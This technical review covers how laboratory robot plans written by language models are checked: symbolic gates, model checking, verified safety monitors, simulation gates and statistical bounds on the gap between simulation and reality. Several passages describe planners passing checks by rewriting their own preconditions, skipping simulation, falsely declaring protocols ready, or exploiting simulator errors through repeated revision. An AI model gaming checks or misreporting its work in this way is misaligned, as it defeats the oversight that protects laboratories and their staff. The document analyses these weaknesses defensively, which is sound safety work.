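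An external test used VirtualHome, another household simulation, in a benchmark with its own model of what actions do. Over 305 tasks, the gate raised the share of executable plans by 3.6 and 3.7 percentage points for two small language models and lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one. It removed redundant steps for every model. It did not change how often the plans achieved their goals, as one would expect from a check on preconditions. Two people rated a sample of SAGE's runs in the original simulator and judged that it completed the task in 53% of them, although about 96% of its steps in that simulator met their preconditions.

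### Who writes the model's rules

Writing the rules by hand takes work. One shortcut is to derive them from logs of attempted actions and their outcomes. Bui and colleagues tried this and recovered 14 of the 16 rules. But such a program learns from failed attempts that, for example, a closed container blocks a placement. These failures are harmless in a simulator but would break vials in a laboratory. The missing rules might also be the most important ones.

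The other shortcut is to let the planner write the rules. In *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025), the language model writes the preconditions and postconditions of larger actions, each of which groups several basic ones. A separate symbolic validator then checks whether the plan is feasible under these conditions. If this check fails, the language model may add, remove or change conditions, so a planner that keeps failing on "door = open" could pass by deleting that condition. The system then also checks the sequence of basic actions, and if that check fails, the language model has to change the actions instead of the conditions. This second check is a real safeguard only if the planner cannot edit the rules for the basic actions.

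### Checking every state the model can reach

Stepping through one plan assumes that every command works as intended and that nothing else happens. Model checking can drop both assumptions. For example, a small version of the dosing device has two yes-or-no variables, whether the door is open and whether the arm is inside, which give four possible states. The only forbidden state is the arm inside with the door closed. The four commands (open the door, close the door, enter and withdraw) may come in any order.

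Suppose the control software has one guard, which lets the arm enter only if the door is open. The model checker starts with the door closed and the arm outside, and tries every permitted command from every state it reaches. It finds a counterexample: open the door, enter, close the door. The engineer adds a second guard, which lets the door close only if the arm is outside. Now the checker reaches three states but cannot reach the fourth, in which the arm is inside and the door is closed. Because it has tried every permitted command in each of the three, it has proved the rule for every sequence of commands, of any length and from any planner.

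The engineer can also model events that happen without a command. If the model allows the door to swing shut by itself, the model checker finds the counterexample again: open the door, enter, the door swings shut. No guard on commands can prevent this, because no command closes the door. If a latch held the door open, the engineer could remove the event from the model, as long as the latch works. Model checking is therefore useful while engineers are still designing the equipment, before there is a plan to check.

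The main difficulty with formal verification is the number of possible states, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable. Four variables give 16 states, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. A rack of ten vials reaches 40 variables if the model records four facts about each vial, such as whether it is capped, contains solid, contains solvent and is in the rack. A program that examined a million states per second would need about 13 days for 40 variables and about 36 years for 50.

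This growth is known as state explosion. It is often less severe than one would expect from the totals, because many combinations are unreachable and modern tools can represent a large set of states with a single formula. Engineers can also divide a system into parts and check each separately. The simplest remedy is to leave variables out, but the model checker then cannot detect errors that involve them.

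### A wrong height passes

Suppose the gripper should descend to 85 mm above the deck to take a vial from the rack, but the planner writes 8.5 mm. In the symbolic model, this command only changes the arm's location from "home" to "rack". Its preconditions hold and no reachable state breaks a rule, but the real gripper hits the rack. The proof is correct, but it can't reveal the error because the model doesn't include heights. A range check may also miss the error, because 8.5 mm could be the right height for picking up a flat plate.

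Developers can reduce this risk by not letting the planner choose coordinates. *SLoSa* (2026) describes a planner whose plans must pass a verifier before a desktop robot arm stacks blocks. In simulated households, the paper uses rules such as opening the refrigerator before picking up the salmon. On the real arm, each symbolic action triggers a motion that people programmed in advance. The verifier does not check the heights in these motions, but the planner cannot change them, and people can test each motion once and reuse it.

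The alternative is to put geometry into the model. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) uses a grid of cells. A cell is unsafe if its volume, enlarged by a margin, touches an obstacle, and it is a goal cell if it lies within the region where the robot should grasp the object. The formula to prove, called "reach-avoid", requires the arm to reach a goal cell without passing through an unsafe one. The software checks the manufacturer's reaching motion against this formula, then produces a certified sequence of commands and executes it.

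In the reported grasping trial, the arm completed the task without a collision. Only the labels changed for pressing an elevator button, with the button marked as the goal and the wall and door frame as unsafe. Such a certificate could catch the 8.5 mm error if the rack is in the grid at its true position, but it would not detect that somebody had moved the rack after the software labelled the cells. Detailed grids also grow quickly. If each joint's full turn is divided into 10-degree steps, an arm with six joints has 36^6 possible positions, or about 2.2 billion.

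### Proving a small safety program

An engineer can also leave the complicated software unverified and verify only a small program that can overrule it. This suits AI planners well, because nobody has to prove anything about the language model. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a four-wheeled robot designed to inspect a nuclear waste store. The robot finds its way with standard, unverified navigation software. A separate safety program reads the robot's laser scanner and orders a stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero after a stop order.

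Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove this property of the safety program:

G (too_close → F stopped)

F means "at some later moment", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually stops. This is weaker than the written requirement that the robot stop immediately. The model checker cannot express time limits, and a robot that stopped after an hour would satisfy the formula. Even a short delay can matter, because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

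The proof also covers only what the safety program records, not how the robot moves. The program has a single rule. If an obstacle is too close, it sends the stop command and then records that the robot has stopped. It does this without measuring the robot's speed, so the proof would still hold if the wheels kept turning.

For the interceptor, the team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The programmer writes a contract for each routine, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always fulfils it. Here the contract requires zero speed if there is a stop request and an unchanged command otherwise. The code has two branches, and each fulfils the contract whatever speed it receives, so Dafny does not need to try out different speeds. Deductive proof can therefore cover unlimited inputs without state explosion, although it becomes harder as programs gain loops and interacting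 parts.

However, Dafny checked a model of the interceptor, while the robot runs a Python version that may behave differently. According to Benjumea and colleagues, the robot resumes driving when stop orders cease, but in the Dafny model a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it. A proof about a model like this needs some evidence that the real program matches the model.

The team therefore also tested the robot in a laboratory, moving obstacles while it drove. It stopped every time, but they do not report the number of trials. The safety program shares its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so a faulty scanner could make both fail. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this lack of separation. They also note that stopping does not always leave a robot safe, for example if it stops next to a hazard.

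The same design would work for the dosing device. A small program could block every command to enter unless the door sensor reads "open". A proof that the program does this would hold for any planner, but the design would still depend on the sensor being accurate.

### When a language model checks its own protocol

Some laboratories have a language model check the plan. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The language model reviews the protocol before the instructions reach the robot. In guided checks, it answers a separate question about each common error, such as whether the protocol uses the right set of vials. In unguided checks, it rereads the whole procedure and the conversation with the user, and corrects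 any errors it finds. It may do this up to five times, until "the agent believes that no errors are found" (Panapitiya and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

A language model's review does not prove that a protocol is correct. The verdict is new text from the same kind of model that wrote the protocol, and nothing guarantees that it is right. SAGE's gate applies the same rules to every plan, gives the same answer each time, and shows which rule a plan broke. Repeating the language model's review may help less than it seems to. If each pass missed 10% of errors independently of the others, only 1 error in 100,000 would get past all five passes. But if the model misses an error because it does not know that a compound is volatile, it will probably miss it on every pass.

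The best configurations scored above 0.89 out of 1 for including the right steps in difficult syntheses. Unguided checks were better at catching wrong chemical amounts, according to a July 2026 article in R&D World, but they sometimes added redundant steps for adding water. The robot fully executed two of the five test experiments. Results improved when an expert worked with the system, but some errors still got through, including missing stir-rate commands, cap settings on the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment.

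A fixed program could catch the first two of these errors with simple rules, for example that stirring may not start until the protocol sets a rate. The unwanted delay is harder to catch, because delays are often legitimate. A language model can flag a step that no rule covers, so it makes sense to let the model suggest problems and new rules, and to let a fixed program decide whether a plan may proceed. AutoLabs already divides the work this way when it writes the robot's file. Panapitiya and colleagues use ordinary code for most of that job because they found that it could produce the file without errors.

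### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than the software, door and arm positions described so far, including the effects of very capable AI systems on the physical world. The physicist Max Tegmark, who developed this proposal with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues for it in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His small example is a neural network that has learned to add numbers. An automated method extracts the network's algorithm as Python code, and Dafny then proves that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark suggests that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

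In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general scheme called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The dosing-device example has the same three parts, but its world model contains only two variables. A model for chemistry or biology would need far more, and the critics doubt that anyone can build one.

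Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs need complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to this. He adds that even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to obtain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals relying on proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

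In reply, supporters cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a system's safety follows from the axioms, a proof exists. This is correct, but it does not show that the axioms describe a real vial, which is what Dickson disputes. Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to write. That would help with long proofs and large programs, but it would not supply missing facts about a new compound.

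A better answer is to design systems that are easy to prove safe. Chip designers already do something similar when they prove small parts of a chip correct and test the assembled design on many random inputs. In a laboratory, an engineer can sometimes replace a hard question about chemistry with an easy one about equipment.

In the solubility test, the liquid must stay below 70 °C. Proving this from the chemistry alone would be hopeless for an unknown solid. But suppose a cut-out keeps the hotplate from ever exceeding 65 °C. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so in a cooler room the plate cannot heat the liquid above 65 °C. This proof about the physical world is valid without a detailed model of ethanol.

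The proof assumes that nothing in the vial gives off heat. The 5 mL of ethanol weighs about 4 g and needs about 10 joules to warm by 1 °C. If the 100 mg of solid decomposed and released 1,500 joules per gram, the resulting 150 joules could warm the liquid by about 15 °C, from 60 °C to 75 °C. A chemist can test the assumption by heating a few milligrams of the solid in a calorimeter, an instrument that measures released heat. Without this test, the proof covers only solids that the laboratory already knows to be stable.

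## Simulating the plan before it runs

A simulator can catch errors that a symbolic check misses, such as the gripper height of 8.5 mm instead of 85 mm. It computes where the gripper would go and, if it includes the rack's shape, predicts that the gripper would hit the rack. Other simulators predict how much ethanol is left in a bottle or how hot a vial will get.

Simulation can be optional or compulsory. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (2026) describes an optional simulation, where users arrange lenses and mirrors in a virtual laboratory and watch the robot's motions before they request a real run. A simulation gate is compulsory and blocks each command from reaching the hardware until it has passed in simulation.

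### The steps of a simulation gate

VERID, a control system for a liquid-handling robot, has such a gate. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, describe it in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*. A gate of this kind works as follows:

1. Copy the current state of the digital twin.
2. Run the planner's commands on the copy.
3. Check the limits along the whole path as well as at the end.
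4. If a check fails, stop and send the first violation to the planner.
5. If the plan passes, check it again just before dispatch.

The simulator works on a copy of the real laboratory's record, so a failed test leaves the original unchanged. It helps if the simulator receives the same commands that the hardware would. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), a single setting determines whether an operation runs in the digital twin or in the physical laboratory. The planner should not control a setting like this, because it could then skip the simulation.

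Collision checks, like checks for temperature peaks, need to cover the whole path, because an arm may start and finish in free space but pass through a pump in between. Checking at intervals can still miss a collision. At half a metre per second, an arm checked every tenth of a second moves 50 mm between checks, enough to miss a collision with a post 20 mm thick. Checking every hundredth of a second reduces the gap to 5 mm. An alternative is to compute the swept volume, which is all the space the arm passes through, and test that for overlaps.

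*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker check. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes a robot's motions, and a physics simulator runs them. The same model then judges success from the final simulated state. One test task is to push a bottle around a box without touching the box, and a brief touch might leave no trace in the final state. If no proposal passes within the allowed attempts, the algorithm as printed still returns the latest one, whereas a gate would have to refuse to run anything.

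The gate stops at the first violation because later predictions may no longer make sense. If the gripper misses the vial in step 1, the simulator could report powder on the chamber floor, a missing vial and a cap with no vial under it, all from one mistake. A useful error message also describes the state of the robot and its surroundings. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that runs generated programs on a virtual copy of an industrial robot's controller. After a failure, the language model receives the controller's error log, along with joint readings, signal values and the positions of nearby objects.

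VERID checks the plan again at dispatch because the laboratory may have changed since the simulation. If the ethanol bottle held 8 mL when the plan passed and another job has since taken 4 mL, the second check finds that the 5 mL the plan needs is no longer available. The robot system in *CoEnv* (2026) handles a similar problem by instructing its language model to recompute movements calculated during planning, since they may be stale. A language model can overlook an instruction, so a fixed check is safer. But VERID's second check compares the plan with the twin, so it cannot detect a change that the twin has not recorded.

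### What each kind of simulator can catch

The table compares four kinds of simulator on the solubility test. The times are rough estimates for one test and depend on the software.

| Simulator | What it computes | An error it catches | An error it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Volumes, tips, lids, positions and elapsed time | The plan needs 5 mL of ethanol and the bottle holds 4 mL | The arm hits the hotplate on its way | Seconds or less |
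| Geometry and collision | Shapes and motions | The gripper descends to 8.5 mm and hits the rack | The vial slips out of the gripper | Seconds, or as long as the real motions |
| Contact physics | Forces, friction, and moving liquid or powder | The vial tips over when the arm releases it | The liquid overheats | Seconds to hours |
| Heat and reactions | Temperatures and concentrations | The liquid never reaches 60 °C | A reaction that nobody entered | Under a second for one vial |

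Bookkeeping is fast because it simulates an hour of waiting by adding an hour to the clock. Geometric simulation can be much slower. PRISM, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, runs its virtual robots in real time, so a protocol with 40 minutes of robot motion takes 40 minutes to test. If the planner needs three attempts, testing could take two hours.

*MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) combines all four kinds of simulation. Its software represents liquids and powders as small particles and calculates how they move when a robot tilts a beaker. In a ten-trial pouring test, the real robot poured 59.6 ± 7.9 mL from a beaker holding about 102 mL, while the simulated robot poured 61.3 ± 4.4 mL from 100 mL.

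The averages are close, but the real amounts varied almost twice as much, so the simulation can underestimate how often a pour would exceed a safety limit. If the receiving beaker overflowed at 75 mL, the simulated figures would give an overflow in about 0.1% of pours and the real figures about 2.6%, assuming the ± figures are standard deviations and the amounts follow a normal distribution.

One pour also failed in simulation but succeeded in reality, because the virtual table was a different size from the real one and the beaker fell off it. A gate would have blocked this good plan, and if that happens often, people will be tempted to switch the gate off.

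### Simulating heat, and a reaction nobody entered

For heat, MATTERIX adds up the flows into and out of each object:

m C dT/dt = sum of heat flows

Here m is the object's mass, C is its specific heat capacity (the energy that warms one unit of mass by one degree), and T is its temperature. The rate of heat flow between two touching objects, or from an object to the air, is proportional to the temperature difference between the two.

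In the solubility test, the ethanol needs about 10 joules to warm by 1 °C. Suppose the hotplate passes 0.05 watts to the liquid for each degree the plate is hotter than the liquid, and the vial loses 0.005 watts for each degree the liquid is above the room's 20 °C. When the liquid is still at 20 °C, a plate at 60 °C supplies 0.05 × 40 = 2 watts, which warms the liquid by 0.2 °C per second. The simulator then repeats the calculation with the new temperature.

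The temperature stops rising when the two flows are equal:

0.05 × (60 − T) = 0.005 × (T − 20)

This gives T ≈ 56 °C, so the liquid never reaches the 60 °C the chemist wanted. Setting the plate to 64 °C brings the liquid to 60 °C and stays below the 65 °C cut-out suggested earlier. Simulating half an hour of heating in one-second steps takes only 1,800 such updates. Darvish and colleagues found that simulating heat slowed their software by about 3% when it ran thousands of copies of a scene at once.

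The equation predicts a runaway reaction only if it includes the reaction as a heat source. Otherwise, the simulator would miss the 15 °C jump from the decomposing solid described above. *Chemistry3D* (2024) presents an earlier simulator that calculates the heat of a reaction and the resulting temperature change, but that calculation also requires knowing which reaction takes place.

Reaction speeds are also uncertain. MATTERIX uses the Arrhenius equation, k = A exp(−E/RT), where k is the rate constant, E is the energy barrier to the reaction, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and A is a constant for the reaction. A reaction with a barrier of 80 kilojoules per mole runs about 30 times faster at 60 °C than at 25 °C, and one with a barrier of 90 runs about 45 times faster.

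Darvish and colleagues rely on chemists' estimates of A and E and call the results semi-quantitative. Their simulated reaction of iodide and hydrogen peroxide ran faster than the real one. The simulation is accurate enough to show that a plan mixes the right chemicals in the right order, but not to determine when the next step can safely begin. The software also cannot simulate gases, so it would not predict the pressure in a sealed vial.

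### Eight tips and a trough 0.8 mm too short

VERID's simulator mainly tracks the position and contents of everything on the robot's deck, down to single wells and pipette tips. It also models enough geometry to tell whether a tool fits into a container. The record persists from one block of commands to the next, so each new program starts from where the last one ended. In all the tests, the planner was a preview version of Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, and the only materials were food dyes and water.

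In one study, the planner had to bring four dye stocks to set concentrations in long troughs, and it tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The command was well formed, but the gate rejected it because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The planner immediately switched to seven tips (63.0 mm) to mix the dye and two groups of four to take samples.

After the run, the eighth channel of the pipette seemed to deliver 28 to 47% less dye than the others, and the ratios between neighbouring dilutions were 15 to 20% off from what was expected. The planner designed an experiment to find out why. All the channels gave matching readings when all eight tips started dry. Channel 8 read low when only tips 1 to 7 had first been used to mix the liquid in the trough, and channel 1 read low when only tips 2 to 8 had been.

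The low channel was the correct one, because mixing had left a film of dye inside the other seven tips. The film washed into the wells and added 4.9 µL to each, so a 12 µL dose became 16.9 µL (41% too much) and a 24 µL dose became 28.9 µL. The ratio was therefore 1.71 instead of 2, an error of 14.5%. The planner found this cause itself, and a human operator decided only which problems to pursue. The short trough probably helped, because if all eight tips had been used for mixing, there would have been no clean tip for comparison.

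In another study, the planner diluted four dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. The measured dilution factors per step were about 1.4 to 1.5 for three dyes and 1.6 to 1.8 for blue. Over 11 steps, a factor of 2 dilutes a dye 2,048-fold, but a factor of 1.45 dilutes it only about 60-fold. The planner detected the discrepancy and suggested poor mixing as the cause.

The human operator found the full explanation by watching video from the side. The tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried about 70% of the dye forward instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. The planner then raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed over the height of the liquid, and the dilution factors rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

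The gate missed the film and the layering because its bookkeeping assumes that a tip delivers exactly the ordered volume and that half of the liquid contains half of the dye. Both plans were physically possible and broke no rule, so only the measurements showed that the results were wrong.

The stored state also let VERID continue after two faults. In the dilution run, an instrument error stopped work after the pipetting. The planner moved the finished plate out of the reader, recalibrated the reader and took the measurements without repeating any transfers. In the trough study, a communication failure interrupted work on the fourth dye, and the run continued from there without redoing the first three. These were favourable cases, because the record was still correct and dyed water does not spoil during a delay. Resuming is harder when a fault makes it unclear whether the record is correct.

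A third study tested whether the planner could learn from such surprises while working out the composition of hidden dye mixtures from camera images. On one set of mixtures, its error score rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds, partly because small pipetted volumes were unreliable. In a new run on another set, the planner had written lessons from the earlier run, such as minimum volumes, and finished with a score of 58. VERID stores these lessons as text for the planner to read, but adding the minimum volumes to the gate would make them binding.

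Delley and colleagues do not report how many plans the gate examined or how many it rejected, rightly or wrongly. They also describe rules against dangerous combinations of chemicals, but tests with dyed water cannot show whether those rules work.

### Closed doors in a virtual laboratory

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives more figures on planners' errors. Its language models turn a published procedure into steps and then into robot commands, which run in a digital twin with the shapes and joints of the real machines. The simulator ignores intended contacts, such as a gripper closing on a plate, and reports any other collision. It also checks that a plate is present when the arm reaches for it and that the arm can reach the position. An error stops the run, and the planner receives an English description naming the objects involved.

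The main case was quantitative PCR, which copies a stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling and measures the copies by fluorescence. Six language models, all from 2025, wrote the robot commands. Five of them left out the commands to open the thermocycler (the instrument that heats and cools the plate) and the plate reader before inserting the plate. On real equipment, the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed machine.

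GPT-5 passed on its first simulated run. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on their second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on their third. The difference came partly from how the models used the error messages. When a message reported one closed machine, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the same mistake everywhere, while Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only that instance, so their next run failed at the other machine.

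Flash-Lite's protocol passed the simulation but left out an essential step, peeling the seal off the plate before the fluorescence reading. The simulator doesn't model how a seal affects the reading, so a person had to find the omission. The model then corrected it in a fourth version.

Much of this checking does not need a physics simulator. A symbolic rule like the one for the dosing device's door would catch the forgotten commands in a fraction of a second, and a similar rule would catch the missing peel. It makes sense to run such checks first and use the slow simulator only for errors that depend on shape and position.

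Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a planner needed the simulator. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that ended with two plates in the same reader. When asked to review its work, the model found the conflict and moved one plate, which blocked a position the other plate needed. It fixed that too and reported that the protocol was ready. But the protocol still put plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way for a transfer. The test used one protocol and one model, so it shows that self-review can fail but not how often.

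The team ran one PCR protocol on the real robots from start to finish. The test wells fluoresced but the control wells did not, and the readings were consistent with those from a scientist's manual run. The other case was Cell Painting, which stains the parts of cells so that a microscope can record their shapes. All six models' commands for it passed on the first simulated run, probably because the protocol uses fewer kinds of robot. The team did not run this protocol on hardware because the laboratory had no automatic plate washer or suitable microscope. PRISM does not simulate liquids, reactions or cells, and a researcher reviews the science of every protocol that passes.

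### Simulating one short motion at a time

PRISM tests a whole protocol before any of it runs, whereas *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) simulates only the next short piece of motion, called a chunk. One language-model agent writes a digital twin of the scene from camera images, including estimates of thickness, mass and friction. Another agent plans a motion and commits to its first chunk, which may last up to about a minute. The software simulates this chunk from the robot's measured state, and the robot executes it only if the simulated motion stays within the robot's limits and produces the results the planner predicted.

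After each chunk, the system compares the prediction with the measurements and corrects the twin. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put bread into a toaster. The simulated gripper lifted a slice, but the real slice stayed in its rack. The planner proposed reducing the simulated slice's thickness from 20 mm to 12 mm. The software replayed the failed chunk with the new thickness, and the simulated bread slipped as the real bread had. The error in the bread's predicted distance from the camera fell from 201 mm to 11 mm. The software accepted the change, and the robot tried again.

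The software accepts such a change only if no measured error in the replay grows by more than its tolerance. It had rejected an earlier guess at the thickness on this basis. A change that passes may still be wrong, because different combinations of values can explain the same measurements. The software also only has to replay the latest chunk, so a correction that explains the last motion may fit earlier ones less well.

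Checking in chunks was slow. One task with a towel lasted about an hour, and nearly all of that time went to the language models' computing rather than to simulation. Building a new twin took about 20 minutes and each planning call took 3 to 6 minutes, while the robot moved for seconds at a time.

These times affect when a robot should test an object before handling it, for example with a gentle squeeze. Wen and Wang show that the test saves time on average if the planned action's chance of success is below

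1 − (cost of the test ÷ cost of a failure)

Suppose a failure loses 30 minutes. If the robot needs 5 minutes for the test and can then adjust one value in the twin, testing saves time on average whenever the action's chance of success without the test is below 83%. If the robot has to rebuild the twin after the test, the whole process takes 25 minutes and the threshold drops to 17%. The formula assumes that the test cannot fail and that the action always succeeds afterwards. It also counts only time, so a laboratory would have to account for the value of the sample as well.

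D-World's gate has two weaknesses. It simulates only the best current estimate of the scene and sets no limit on contact forces. The planner also writes the expectations that its own chunk must meet, which is the same weakness as letting it write its own preconditions. Wen and Wang report individual episodes with a towel and a toaster, but no success rates or comparison with other methods.

### Checking the whole plan or one piece at a time

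Simulating the whole plan reveals problems that would occur late in the run. If the ethanol bottle holds only 4 mL, a full simulation detects the shortage before the robot doses any powder. A system that checks only the next chunk would weigh out 100 mg of a scarce solid before detecting that it could not finish.

A single early check can miss small errors that add up. Suppose each of six steps can shift a vial by 1 mm and the gripper tolerates a total shift of 4 mm. The simulation doesn't model these shifts, so the plan passes, but the real vial may be out of tolerance after the fifth step. If the system measures the vial's position before every step, the error stays at about 1 mm.

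The robot trials in *RESET* (2026) show when a single check is enough. Programs developed in simulation ran unchanged on real robots. Three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 210 of 240 trials (88%). The Unitree G1, a humanoid, succeeded in only 13 of 40 (33%), compared with 84% in simulation on the same tasks. Its body shifted whenever its arms moved, and the programs did not correct for this.

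The same paper compares individual trials. After each real trial on two of the fixed robots, the software recreated the object layout in simulation and ran the same program. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials on one robot and 90% on the other. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI systems that write robot programs, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot.

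A laboratory can combine the two approaches by simulating the whole plan first, then measuring after each step and simulating the rest again. This is slow with a real-time simulator. If each of six steps takes 5 minutes, one full simulation takes 30 minutes, but simulating all the remaining steps before each step takes 30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 105 minutes. It is faster to recheck the rest of the plan with the bookkeeping simulator and use the detailed one only for the next step. In the solubility test, the laboratory would check before each step that enough ethanol and a vented cap remain, and would simulate the heating again from a new temperature reading just before the hotplate switches on.

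## What a passed simulation does not show

A plan that passes its simulation works in the simulator, but the real equipment may behave differently from what the simulator predicts. This difference is called the simulation-to-reality gap, and it caused VERID's wrong dilutions. More computing lets a laboratory simulate more cases but does not make the simulator more accurate.

### Four sources of error

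In the solubility test, the simulator predicted that a hotplate at 64 °C would bring the liquid to 60 °C. This prediction could be wrong for several reasons.

The simulation may start from a wrong state. Suppose the record lists 5 mL of pure ethanol in a vial, but the ethanol is the common 96% grade. The vial then contains about 0.2 mL of water, which can change how much of the solid dissolves.

A parameter may be wrong. The simulation used a heat flow of 0.05 watts per degree from the plate to the liquid. If the vial has a slightly curved base and the true figure is 0.02, the liquid settles at about 55 °C. The chemist may then conclude that the solid does not dissolve at 60 °C, although the liquid never got that hot.

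The simulator may also leave out some physics, such as the decomposition of the solid. If the reaction releases its 150 joules over 75 seconds, the liquid rises from 60 °C to about 72 °C, above the 70 °C limit, but the simulator still predicts 60 °C.

Finally, the simulated cases may differ from those that occur in the laboratory. If every simulated powder flows freely, a thousand successful doses are little evidence that dosing will work with a sticky solid, even if the simulator could have modelled one.

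These errors have different remedies. A fresh measurement corrects a wrong starting state, calibration corrects a parameter, and a wider range of test cases helps with unfamiliar materials. Missing physics is the hardest to fix because nothing in the simulator's output points to it. The kind of error a reagent impurity causes depends on the simulator. If the simulator has a variable for water content, an unnoticed 4% water content is a wrong starting value. If it has no such variable, the error is missing physics, and measuring the reagent cannot improve the prediction.

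### What a series of successes supports

Suppose a laboratory simulates a plan n times, each time with a randomly chosen starting position, powder and room temperature, and sees no failures. If the plan's failure rate in the simulator is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

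Three hundred simulated runs without a failure support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in simulation, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With 30,000 runs and no failures, the bound falls to 0.01%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the exact bound for any number of failures. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

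The runs have to be independent. If the simulator contains no randomness, 300 runs from the same starting state count as one run. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) reports making a less obvious version of this mistake. He had counted 3,200 simulated trajectories, but they overlapped so much that they amounted to four independent ones.

Vincent and colleagues also assume, for their basic bound, that the simulator reproduces the real system's behaviour exactly, including its randomness. They acknowledge that this never holds in practice. The bound of 0.01% therefore applies to the simulator, and extending it to the laboratory requires a limit on how much the simulator and the real system differ.

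### The limit that more runs cannot remove

One way to measure the gap is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a list of separate outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The table shows invented probabilities for the dosing step.

| Outcome | In the simulator | In the laboratory |
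|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 97% | 95% |
| Short dose | 2% | 3% |
| Spilled powder | 1% | 1% |
| Broken vial | 0% | 1% |

The differences are 2, 1, 0 and 1 percentage points, so the distance is half their sum, or 2 percentage points (0.02). If the laboratory counts everything except a correct dose as a failure, the failure rate is 3% in the simulator and 5% in reality, which is the largest gap this distance allows. If it counts only broken vials as failures, the real rate is 1%, but the simulator will never show a failure.

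Failure is an event like any other, so its real probability can exceed its simulated probability by at most the total variation distance:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + TV

If the laboratory can establish only that the distance is at most 0.02, simulated runs without a failure support these bounds:

| Simulated runs | Bound in the simulator | Bound in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
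| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

No number of simulated runs can bring the last column below 2%. Vincent and colleagues measure the gap differently, using the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which counts only shifts towards worse results. When a run can only succeed or fail, this distance is the amount by which the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one, and the limit is the same.

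The user has to supply this distance, and Vincent and colleagues concede that specifying it may be difficult. A laboratory could estimate it by counting real failures, but establishing 2% would take about 150 real runs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, those runs would support a 2% bound without any simulator.

### Revising a plan until it passes

A gate that returns errors to the planner also selects the plans that run. Suppose that of every 100 plans, 50 are sound, 45 have a fault that the simulator detects, and 5 have a fault that it misses. If the gate only refuses the 45, then 5 tasks in 100 go wrong. If the planner instead replaces each refused plan until one passes, and the new plans have the same mix of faults, all 100 tasks run. Of every 55 plans that pass, 5 are faulty, so about 9 tasks in 100 go wrong.

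The mix can also get worse with each revision. Suppose the simulated rack is 5 mm lower than the real one, and the planner is revising the arm's path to shorten it. It gradually lowers the path until the gripper passes 3 mm above the simulated rack, and therefore 2 mm below the top of the real one. The original path, with 20 mm of clearance, would have been safe despite the error in the model. Because the search favours whatever scores well, the planner can exploit the error without detecting it.

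In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this effect simulation optimization bias and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage a robot. They studied policies, which are programs that choose a robot's next motion from its sensor readings and are often trained neural networks.

Singh measured an extreme case with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. He trained walking policies inside learned simulators, neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the robot's next state, and then tested the policies in a separate physics simulator. A policy trained in the simulator released by the robot's researchers fell in 10% of test episodes. Policies trained in three simulators Singh had rebuilt scored about twice as well or better during training, but fell in every test episode.

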